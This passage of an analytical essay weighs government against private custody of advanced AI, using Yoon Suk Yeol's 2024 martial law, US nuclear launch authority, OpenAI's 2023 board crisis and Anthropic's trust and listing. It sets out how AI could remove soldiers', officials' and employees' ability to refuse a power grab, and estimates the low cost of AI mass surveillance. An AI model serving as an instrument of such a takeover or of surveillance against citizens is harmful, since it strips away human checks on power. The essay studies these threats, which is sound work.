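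Regan, Seo and Bae (2026), in *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, describe armed soldiers arriving by helicopter and trying to storm the National Assembly chamber while citizens, politicians and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances. Troops also occupied the National Election Commission. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 Assembly members demand it. At 1.02am, 190 members voted unanimously to do so, including 18 of the 108 from Yoon's own party. Yoon gave in within six hours of declaring martial law.

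The soldiers' conduct helped defeat Yoon's attempt, though people disagree about how much. The Constitutional Court later attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that a superior told him to drag members out of the building, and that he told reinforcements to stop before they crossed a bridge on the way there. GIGA gives the soldiers much less credit. Yoon had put loyalists in crucial military posts, and GIGA argues that the attempt failed only because the opposition and civil society mobilised so fast, and that a less amateurish one might have worked.

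These accounts can be reconciled. Most of the soldiers went where their commanders sent them, but many were slow and hardly any were willing to hurt the people in their way, so unarmed civilians could delay them for long enough. The crowd would have achieved much less against troops who were prepared to shoot.

The legal checks then worked well. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended him from office, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. In February 2026, 443 days after the decree, a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026), the judges ruled that martial law intended to disable the legislature can be an insurrection even when it looks like an exercise of constitutional authority. They called the decision to send troops to the Assembly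 the core of the case. The court also sentenced the former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years and convicted two senior police chiefs.

The life sentence is not final. Prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty, and the verdict is due on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Yoon maintains that he only wanted to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power. South Korea's Supreme Court has already upheld a seven-year sentence against him in a separate case, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

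Another of the trials shows the danger of an obedient chain of command. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that an appeal court found Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a response and so create the conditions for martial law. The court said he believed he could use his authority as commander-in-chief for political gain. Yoon's lawyers say the flights were a response to balloons full of rubbish North Korea had sent south. If the court is right, civilian control worked as designed. An elected president gave the order, the armed forces carried it out, and nobody stopped the operation in time to prevent the decree.

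### The same night with an automated army

If Yoon had commanded machines that obeyed only him, the Assembly would probably never have held its vote. Its members needed two and a half hours to gather and get past the soldiers and police. Machines could have sealed the building before the required 151 members arrived, and a crowd could not have shamed them into holding back. The members might have met somewhere else, but Yoon would have had no practical reason to respect their vote.

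Even if Yoon had had an automated army, the 18 members of his party could still have turned against him, because automating an army doesn't require automating the legislature. In 2024, the security forces, the civil service and the public saw from these defections that the president was losing. The defections would have mattered much less if he had no longer needed any of these people.

Courts would have a similar problem, because judges depend on other people to enforce their rulings. After his impeachment, Yoon used his security staff to stop investigators from detaining him in early January 2025. They detained him on 15 January, when most of the guards stood aside. A president with loyal robot guards could have stayed in his residence indefinitely, and the court would have had no defendant to sentence a year later.

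The threat of prison would deter fewer people if AI systems did officials' work. Yoon needed officials such as his justice minister, Park Sung-jae. The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026) reports that Park told the head of the prison service to check how much room the prisons had, and asked for the official in charge of travel bans to report to work. The court ruled that these instructions made him a key participant in an insurrection. Any official who remembers the case will think carefully before passing on a similar order. An AI system that counted prison places for the president would have no career or freedom to lose, so the threat of prison would deter only the president and the few people who configured the system.

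Foreign pressure would probably survive best. Chin and Wright say that international condemnation can help to defeat a coup, and other governments would still have their own armies, markets and AI. South Korea depends heavily on trade and on its alliance with the United States, but a superpower with the world's best AI would have less to fear from its allies' disapproval.

All of this assumes that the machines obey the president personally, which they need not do, and the danger exists under private custody too. But replacing people who could refuse orders seriously weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, because he cites "generals refusing to follow illegal orders" as an example of the norms that restrain the government. He also warns in a footnote that a lab's chief executive could stage a coup without help from employees, most of whom AI would already have replaced. He doesn't apply the same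 reasoning to the generals' soldiers, but if automation removes the human check inside a lab, it can do so inside an army too.

South Korea's example therefore supports putting a decisive weapon under an elected government as long as using it requires many people's cooperation. The argument is much weaker if their cooperation is no longer needed, unless the law and the design of the machines provide another check in place of people's ability to refuse.

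### The president's authority to launch nuclear weapons

In his fourth premise, Aschenbrenner uses nuclear weapons as the model of a dangerous technology in responsible hands. In the United States, the president alone can order their use. No law requires the agreement of Congress, the defence secretary, any general or a judge. A president would normally talk to advisers first, then read out a code to prove their identity. Military officers would send the order to the crews, and land-based missiles could be in the air within minutes.

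This system has strong protections against an unauthorised launch. The codes confirm that the order comes from the president, and a single crew member can't fire a missile alone. But they don't protect against a president who gives an authentic order for a terrible reason. In 1973 Air Force Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

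The remaining check is that officers must refuse an unlawful order. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that they would be entitled to do so. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know exactly. Feaver was more reassuring at the same hearing. He said that if the president woke the military with an unexpected order, rather than the military waking the president to warn of an attack, many people would have to cooperate, and they would ask questions. So even with nuclear weapons, the protection against a bad president comes from people who might hesitate.

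The country accepts this arrangement mostly because a president might have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. Advanced AI could create the same time pressure. Aschenbrenner himself expects a year of life-or-death decisions, with the situation changing every week and robots moving ten to a hundred times faster than people. Under those conditions, a government would be tempted to give one person the final say over superintelligence and to treat consultation as too slow.

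Aschenbrenner's best reply is that no president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, despite having the power to do so. This is real evidence of restraint in war, but very weak evidence of restraint at home, because nuclear weapons are almost useless for a self-coup. A president can't use a warhead to arrest a judge or count votes, and bombing an American city would destroy part of the country he wanted to rule. Superintelligence could help with all the ordinary work of taking over a government. Aschenbrenner's better comparison is to the US military, which could already seize power if it wanted to. But it would need its soldiers to agree, and automation could remove that check.

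Nuclear history includes one outside check on the president, and Aschenbrenner recommends something like it. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use atomic weapons against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent before the bombing of Japan. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain, and in January 1948, less than five years after the agreement, the British gave up their right of consent in return for a limited exchange of information. If allies are to restrain an American AGI project, they will need something the US government can't take away so easily, such as control over chips or computing power that the project depends on.

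## Whether boards, investors and employees can restrain a chief executive

Aschenbrenner trusts constitutional checks partly because the labs' own checks failed so quickly in 2023. If he is right about the labs, a chief executive who wanted to misuse AGI would meet little resistance inside the company, and private control would carry a high risk of a power grab by executives. Directors, shareholders, employees and courts can all restrain a chief executive, but only if they have some power over the executive, a reason to use it, and enough information to know when.

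Directors have the most direct power, because in an American company the board hires and dismisses the chief executive.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. It later added a for-profit arm to raise money, but the charity's board kept control of the whole organisation. By November 2023 the board had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman. The board was unusually free to dismiss its chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, so they could lawfully make a decision that cost investors a fortune.

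On Friday 17 November the other four directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did.

On Saturday investors began pressing for Altman's return. Staff asked the directors for an explanation, which they mostly declined to give. Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research team.

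On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, though he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

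OpenAI's directors never lost their legal power to keep Altman out. But using it would have left the company with almost no staff, while Microsoft, which had rights to OpenAI's technology, continued the work with the same people. The employees also had money at stake, since the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

The Altman case is weaker evidence than Aschenbrenner suggests, because nobody has shown that the directors caught him doing anything like seizing power. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened, and that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. The reviewers, from the law firm WilmerHale, also concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. A board that could show its staff evidence of a serious crime would have a much better chance of keeping them.

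In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a stake then worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The Foundation can appoint and replace the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. However, when the restructuring took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they would have been supervising themselves. The new structure also did nothing to reduce the board's dependence on employees who might quit.

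### Anthropic's trust and its stock-market listing

In 2023, Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI in 2020, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who can elect and remove some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust is designed to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company, and their power over the board would grow in stages. The trustees choose their own successors. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would have to persuade the directors to do it, or replace directors until the board agreed.

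The trust did not always fill all the seats that would give it a board majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described the seven-seat board as it stood in early October 2026. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected one director, and the trust had elected three, leaving its fourth seat vacant. If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, Dario Amodei would have had the casting vote.

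Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 and sold $81.3 billion of shares, which The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) called the largest initial offering on record. For the listing it adopted five classes of share, set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*:

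| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the votes in all |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
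| N | Mostly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

The founders' majority was new. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before and that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. If the founders had held only ordinary shares, outside investors could have outvoted them soon after the listing.

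According to most accounts, the trust fills four of the seven board seats, and the founders and public shareholders fill the other three. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects only three directors directly. It nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that director, and the founders are likely to control the committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on it. Nasdaq allows this because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which does not need a fully independent nominating committee.

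Suppose the trust's three directors wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei, but he, his sister and the third shareholder-elected director all voted against it. The trust's fourth nominee would cast the deciding vote, and the founders would have had a chance to reject that person beforehand. The nominee might still vote against the founders, as Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, voted against Altman. But the trustees couldn't rely on that, and they couldn't replace the nominee without the committee's consent.

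It may also be possible to override the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The agreement governing the trust was not public when loops examined the structure, and loops presumed that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust would be weakest in a crisis like OpenAI's, with the staff united behind the founders.

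Mowshowitz also complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The trustees added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Experience of public institutions may be more useful than technical knowledge of AI for preventing a power grab, provided the trustees can find out what is happening inside the company.

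The founders restrain one another. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so Dario Amodei needs the support of at least three of the other six. Founders can lose their place by leaving Anthropic or selling too many shares, and their special votes begin to lapse once only two founders or successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This protects better against one ambitious person than giving the same votes to the chief executive alone. It protects much less against the group, whose members have worked together for years and include a brother and sister.

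The trust has no public record of opposing Anthropic's chief executive. HeadTopics quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly.

### Chief executives who elect their own boards

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder. His shares carry ten votes each, which gives him roughly 60% of the votes for about 13% of the company. The directors can legally dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Investors tolerate such arrangements in many technology companies, partly because they believe founders make better long-term decisions when nobody can remove them. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* gives Zuckerberg and Evan Spiegel of Snap as examples.

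Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, also has founders with special shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control slightly more than half the votes, but neither is chief executive. Sundar Pichai holds that job and can be dismissed, so Alphabet has a real check on its chief executive. That check consists largely of the two founders, who answer to no one else in the company.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. According to The Straits Times, SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026 concentrated power in his hands. His car company, Tesla, has no special founder shares, and its investors have had to decide how much control to give him. In October 2025 Musk told them he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over Tesla, because shareholders might one day remove him. Two weeks later, more than 75% of the votes cast approved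 a pay package that could increase his control by raising his stake to about a quarter.

One argument for founder control is that it makes it hard for a foreign government, a rival or a president's wealthy friends to buy enough shares to take over a lab. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's own warning that its structure could obstruct an unwanted merger or an attempt by shareholders to remove directors. More protection from a hostile buyer means less protection from the founders themselves, and most of the leading labs have chosen protection from buyers.

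### Why investors may not object

In an ordinary company, shareholders can vote out directors, reject a merger or sue. They can also refuse to put in more money, which used to be a serious threat to AI labs because training a frontier model costs so much. Anthropic's listing weakened that threat. The Tech Portal reports that even before the share sale, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and $69.8 billion of payments due within 12 months.

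Suppliers have more leverage than most shareholders because a lab can't train a model without chips and data centres. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. But these suppliers earn more when the lab grows. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC also invested $26 billion in Anthropic alongside the public offering, so they have reasons both as investors and as suppliers to keep providing it with computing power.

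An investor will usually object to misconduct that lowers the share price. Power may raise it. Imagine that a lab's chief executive is quietly gaining control over parts of the state, and that an investor owns $10 billion of the shares. There is a 90% chance that the plan brings contracts and monopolies worth another $5 billion to the investor, and a 10% chance that it fails and wipes out the stake. The expected change is

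0.9 × $5 billion − 0.1 × $10 billion = +$3.5 billion.

These invented numbers illustrate why an investor might stay quiet. A shareholder can lose no more than the money invested, even if a coup ends constitutional government for everyone else. Large pension and index funds have a better reason to object, since they own shares in thousands of companies that a coup could ruin. But they would have to foresee the coup, and even then they couldn't outvote Zuckerberg or Anthropic's founders.

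Meta shows how little shareholders can do without a majority of the votes. Activist investors raised concerns about child safety at its annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, The Straits Times reports.

Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives Anthropic's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", but the general public has no right to sue if the company neglects that purpose.

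### What employees have managed to stop

Employees have no legal right to overrule a chief executive, but they can resign, refuse work or tell outsiders. Google's staff did all three in 2018 to oppose Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter asking Google to leave the programme and promise never to build technology for war, and roughly a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

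The protest worked because Google needed its engineers far more than it needed one fairly small contract, but Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir. Employees who win a concession also have to keep enough power to defend it. Google dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons from its principles.

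Staff showed far more strength in the OpenAI letter of 2023 than in the Maven protest, and they used it to save a chief executive from his board. They would not necessarily have helped him commit a crime. But staff who own shares, admire their founder and distrust the directors may easily take the wrong side in a dispute whose facts they can't check. A careful plotter would give them a respectable account of events, and the directors might be unable to rebut it without revealing confidential information.

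The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 2026 concerned the speed of AI development, which employees will find harder to change than a single contract. A lab that slows down alone may lose its position to a rival, which would also reduce the value of its employees' shares. Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's prospectus that the company accepts internal evaluators but will not slow down further unless the whole industry does. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Dario Amodei went further on the day of the listing, promising to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems were safe and saying Anthropic would not bend to "business or political pressure". If he changed his mind, employees could hold him to his promise only by making it damaging to break.

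### When AI does the research

OpenAI's employees won in 2023 because they could take most of the company's ability to do research with them. That threat gets weaker as AI takes over their work. Let *a* be the share of research that AI can do without the staff, and *q* the share of staff who leave. If people and AI can simply replace one another, the research left after a walkout is

*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

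In 2023 the share of research done by AI, *a*, was close to zero, so if 90% of its staff had left, OpenAI would have kept only about a tenth of its research capacity. With *a* at 80%, it would keep 82% after the same walkout, and a determined chief executive could accept that loss. A rival would also have less reason to hire all the departing staff, because they could not lawfully bring the AI or the data centres with them.

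The labs' own figures suggest that *a* is rising, although none measures it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) attributed more than 80% of the code the company merged in May to Claude, but someone still has to decide what code to write and whether it works. A more relevant Anthropic post, from September, estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

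In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours. In an outside study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

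Employees therefore probably still have a great deal of leverage in late 2026. That leverage may not decline smoothly. If AI did 95% of the research but every result needed a person's approval, the formula would be wrong, because a walkout by a few approvers could stop all the research. Each approver would have more power than any OpenAI employee had in 2023, but a chief executive could more easily select so few people for loyalty, pay them enormous sums or watch them.

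The labs want to remove this dependence on employees for commercial reasons, whether or not their executives seek power. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

Automation could strengthen a board as well. If AI had done most of OpenAI's research in 2023, the staff's threat to leave would have been much less damaging, and the directors might have held out against Altman. But his dismissal would have taken effect only if the AI systems and the people with the passwords obeyed the board rather than him. Labs could ensure in advance that a dismissed chief executive loses control of the models, and have outsiders test the safeguards.

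Employees can also act as witnesses, a role in which their numbers matter less. One engineer with documents can alert a director, a journalist or a regulator, and some frontier AI laws now protect those who do. But engineers can report only what they see, and they would see less in a lab that gave most of its sensitive work to AI.

### Courts and attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have restrained OpenAI more effectively than its own board did. They had this power because OpenAI was a charity based in California and incorporated in Delaware, and attorneys general can sue to stop people misusing a charity's assets. Both are elected, and neither stood to gain from a higher valuation of the company.

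In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the charity would have given up control of the business. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. To get their agreement to the final restructuring that October, it also accepted that the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The company must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance. Directors may still be unwilling to confront a chief executive, but these terms give someone outside the company legal grounds to ask questions.

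OpenAI faced this restraint because it happened to start as a charity. Anthropic, Meta and xAI did not, so a state attorney general worried about their chief executives would have to rely on other laws.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was a private attempt to enforce the same charitable purpose. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and given it much of its early money, and he claimed that Altman and Brockman betrayed its mission by turning it into a business. He asked for Altman's removal, the reversal of the 2025 restructuring and $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. SFist puts the damages he sought at $79 billion to $134 billion.

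On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jurors found that both deadlines had passed before he filed in 2024. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. Musk said he would appeal. SFist reported that a question about antitrust law remained open.

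The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk did own a rival lab. But rivals are often the only private parties with enough money and motive to bring such a case, so they deserve a hearing despite their mixed motives. The delay is more worrying, because courts that can still undo a merger or award damages years later may be unable to undo a power grab. Musk sued in 2024 over a transformation that had begun years earlier, and the verdict came in 2026.

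### A chief executive can be arrested

The best reply to these weaknesses is that a chief executive commands no police force. In December 2022 police in the Bahamas arrested Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a month after his company collapsed. A New York court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison, despite the large sums he had given to American politicians. Yoon's security staff kept investigators out of the South Korean president's residence for days, but a lab's security guards would be very unlikely to fight the FBI. The US Justice Department can prosecute a chief executive, but it has long held that it can't prosecute a sitting president.

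This is a strong reason to think that chief executives who act alone would fail. It supports giving each of them a chance of success nearer 4% than 20% in the earlier calculation comparing the two kinds of custody. It also means that directors and employees only need to notice a crime and report it while the police are still stronger than the company, rather than defeat the chief executive themselves.

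The police need evidence of a crime, and the early steps towards a power grab, such as replacing staff with AI, may break no law. By the time anyone committed an obvious crime, the company might have the robots or hacking tools to resist arrest.

A friendly president could also protect the executive. Lee Jae-yong, the head of Samsung, went to prison for bribery in a scandal that brought down South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye. In August 2022 a later president, Yoon Suk Yeol, pardoned Lee, saying the country needed his help with the economy. An AI company could be at least as important to the American economy as Samsung is to South Korea's, and a US president can pardon any federal crime. The president can't pardon state crimes, so state prosecutors could still act, but they would need local police and courts to cooperate, and the company might have the federal government on its side.

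## What changes when AI is added to police, military and legal powers

A president controls the federal police, who could arrest an AI company's chief executive, and has many other legal powers that no company has. Critics of a national AGI project argue that the government should not also own the AI that would make those powers easier to use.

AI could do police, military and legal work more cheaply than staff, make better decisions, or reduce the number of people in a position to object. Cheaper work and better decisions help an honest government as much as a corrupt one, but having fewer people who can object mostly helps a corrupt one.

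| Power | What AI could add | Main gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful force | Drones and robots that patrol or fight | Fewer people able to object |
| Arrest | Face matching, location tracking, lists of people to detain | Cheaper labour |
| Prosecution | A search of someone's records for any possible offence, and draft charges | Cheaper labour and fewer people able to object |
| Taxation | Choosing whom to audit | Better judgement, or fewer people able to object if a leader misuses it |
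| Compulsory access to data | Reading everything the state can collect | Cheaper labour |
| Classification | Secret projects that need very few cleared staff | Fewer people able to object |
| Emergency powers | Preparing and carrying out many orders at once | Cheaper labour |
| Banning rivals | Little directly, but a ban could leave the state with the only advanced AI | Exclusive access |

Companies have weaker versions of some of these powers. They hire guards, make staff sign confidentiality agreements and collect a lot of data from their customers. But customers can close their accounts, and a company can't imprison people for ignoring its requests for documents.

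Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and people in civilian jobs can object too. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) points out that an institution's staff can refuse an unethical task or tell the public about it. In 1972, for example, Richard Nixon's White House gave Johnnie Walters, head of the US tax service, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters locked it in a safe and did nothing with it. An AI system might be better than his staff at spotting tax evasion, but it would have investigated the people on the list if someone had configured it to take orders from the White House.

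An official's refusal doesn't always achieve much, because the official can be replaced. In September 2025 Erik Siebert, the chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia, left under pressure after doubting the evidence against opponents of President Trump. His replacement, Lindsey Halligan, had never prosecuted a case, but within days she obtained an indictment of James Comey, a former FBI director. A judge dismissed the indictment in November because the government had appointed Halligan unlawfully. AI could give one willing prosecutor the equivalent of a full staff, but that prosecutor would still need a grand jury to approve the charges and a judge to hear the case.

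### Emergency powers

A US president can gain extra powers by declaring a national emergency. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, counts 137 statutory powers that may become available this way, and another 13 that may become available only if Congress declares the emergency.

*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) explains that the National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives the president broad discretion to decide what counts as an emergency. Declaring one unlocks standby powers in many other laws. Some of these let a president shut down or take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval, or control domestic transport. None of them overrides constitutional rights.

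Apart from imposing economic sanctions, presidents used emergency powers sparingly until 2019, when Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. He declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with 11 in Joe Biden's four years.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026) announced a recent emergency declaration, on 26 August, covering the electricity grid. According to *Trump Declares National Emergency to Protect Power Systems From Foreign Threats* (2026), a report on the White House statement by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the order bans foreign electrical equipment and software that could let outsiders into the grid or disrupt it, and directs the energy secretary to identify the suppliers covered. This is a fairly ordinary use of emergency powers against a plausible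 threat, and Trump declared a similar emergency in 2020. But it gave officials a say over who can supply equipment that every AI data centre depends on, without needing a vote in Congress.

Emergencies can also last for decades. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reports that every president since George W. Bush has extended the emergency he declared three days after 9/11. Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but it rarely does, and a president can veto its decision, as Trump did in 2019. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* proposes a two-year limit on any emergency a president declares. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress in November to start imposing limits. Heritage is conservative and Somin is a libertarian, so this concern isn't confined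 to Trump's opponents on the left.

AI would let a small staff use many of the 137 powers at once, though it would not add to them. To freeze the assets of 10,000 people, officials would have to identify them, find their accounts and write a justification for each case. AI might do most of this overnight, while a court could take weeks to hear the first challenge.

Even without AI, governments can act before courts can stop them. In March 2025 the Trump administration used the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to fly more than a hundred Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. A judge ordered the government to turn the planes around while they were in the air, but they landed there anyway. Most of the prisoners had no criminal record, according to Goitein. Courts can take a long time to stop a policy. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law Trump had used for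 his worldwide tariffs did not authorise tariffs, about a year after he first used it to impose them.

Goitein worries most about presidents who claim emergency powers that don't exist. In 2025 Trump threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control of the police in Washington, DC, beyond a 30-day legal limit, although none of the 137 emergency powers covers that police force. An AI system would carry out an order based on such a claim if its designers had told it to accept the president's interpretation of the law.

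### What it costs to watch a whole population

Mass surveillance used to require an enormous staff. Münkel's *Staatssicherheit* (2015), a collection of essays on East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, puts its full-time staff at about 91,000 in October 1989. The Stasi had one employee for every 180 inhabitants, while the Soviet KGB had one for almost 600. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a historian's estimate that the Stasi also had about 189,000 informers. Together, staff and informers made up roughly one in 60 East Germans.

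Much of the Stasi's work was tedious. Full-time staff in postal uniforms filtered the country's letters in secret rooms at 15 sorting offices, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi files. Another department, with more than 2,300 people, monitored cross-border phone calls and foreign radio traffic, according to Münkel. Only a fairly small part of the Stasi's staff pursued dissidents, critical writers and the churches, while mass surveillance and its paperwork needed more and more people. After 1983 the Stasi could hardly grow because the state was short of money.

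To compare this with the cost of AI, suppose that all 91,000 employees had done nothing except read other people's communications. This overstates how much they could have reviewed, since many of them had other jobs. The estimate also makes these assumptions:

- Each employee reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day and 230 days a year, which comes to 27.6 million words.
- Three words make about four tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for.
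- The AI writes one token of notes for every 50 tokens it reads.
- It costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, roughly in line with the price of smaller commercial models in 2026.
- A human employee costs $100,000 a year, including overheads.

The staff could read 91,000 × 27.6 million words, or about 2.5 trillion words a year, which is 3.35 trillion tokens. The AI would cost

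3.35 million × $1 + 67,000 × $5 ≈ $3.7 million a year.

The human staff would cost $9.1 billion, about 2,500 times as much as the AI. Even if the model were ten times as expensive and had to read everything three times, the AI would cost about $110 million, just over 1% as much as the staff.

The United States has about 340 million people, so matching the Stasi's ratio of staff to population would take 1.9 million staff and cost $189 billion a year. If each American writes or speaks 10,000 words a day over phones and computers, AI could review all of it for about $1.8 billion a year at the original prices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) warns that AI surveillance could enable authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people, and the cost of reviewing their communications would not prevent it.

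These figures leave out the cost of collecting, transcribing and storing the communications, and of acting on the results. If the AI flagged one American in 10,000 each day, and an officer needed a day to check each case, the government would need about 54,000 officers. They would cost $5.4 billion a year, three times as much as the AI. Because terrorists are so rare, nearly everyone the AI flagged would be innocent, and an honest police force might find the system close to useless. A government that wanted to frighten people would have less reason to care about false alarms.

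AI also can't analyze a conversation that nobody has recorded. The Stasi placed informers at pub tables and family parties because people hid their real opinions in public. Phones and cameras now record far more of daily life, but careful dissidents can still leave their phones at home.

The Stasi's history also gives little reason to rely on privacy law alone. Its mass interception of letters and phone calls generally broke East Germany's own laws, but the staff followed internal orders and believed they were in the right. The law mattered less than the staff's eventual passivity. In 1989 they were heavily armed, but as Münkel recounts, they did not resist when the Berlin Wall opened or when protesters occupied their offices. An automated secret police might have resisted.

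### How police and immigration agencies already use AI

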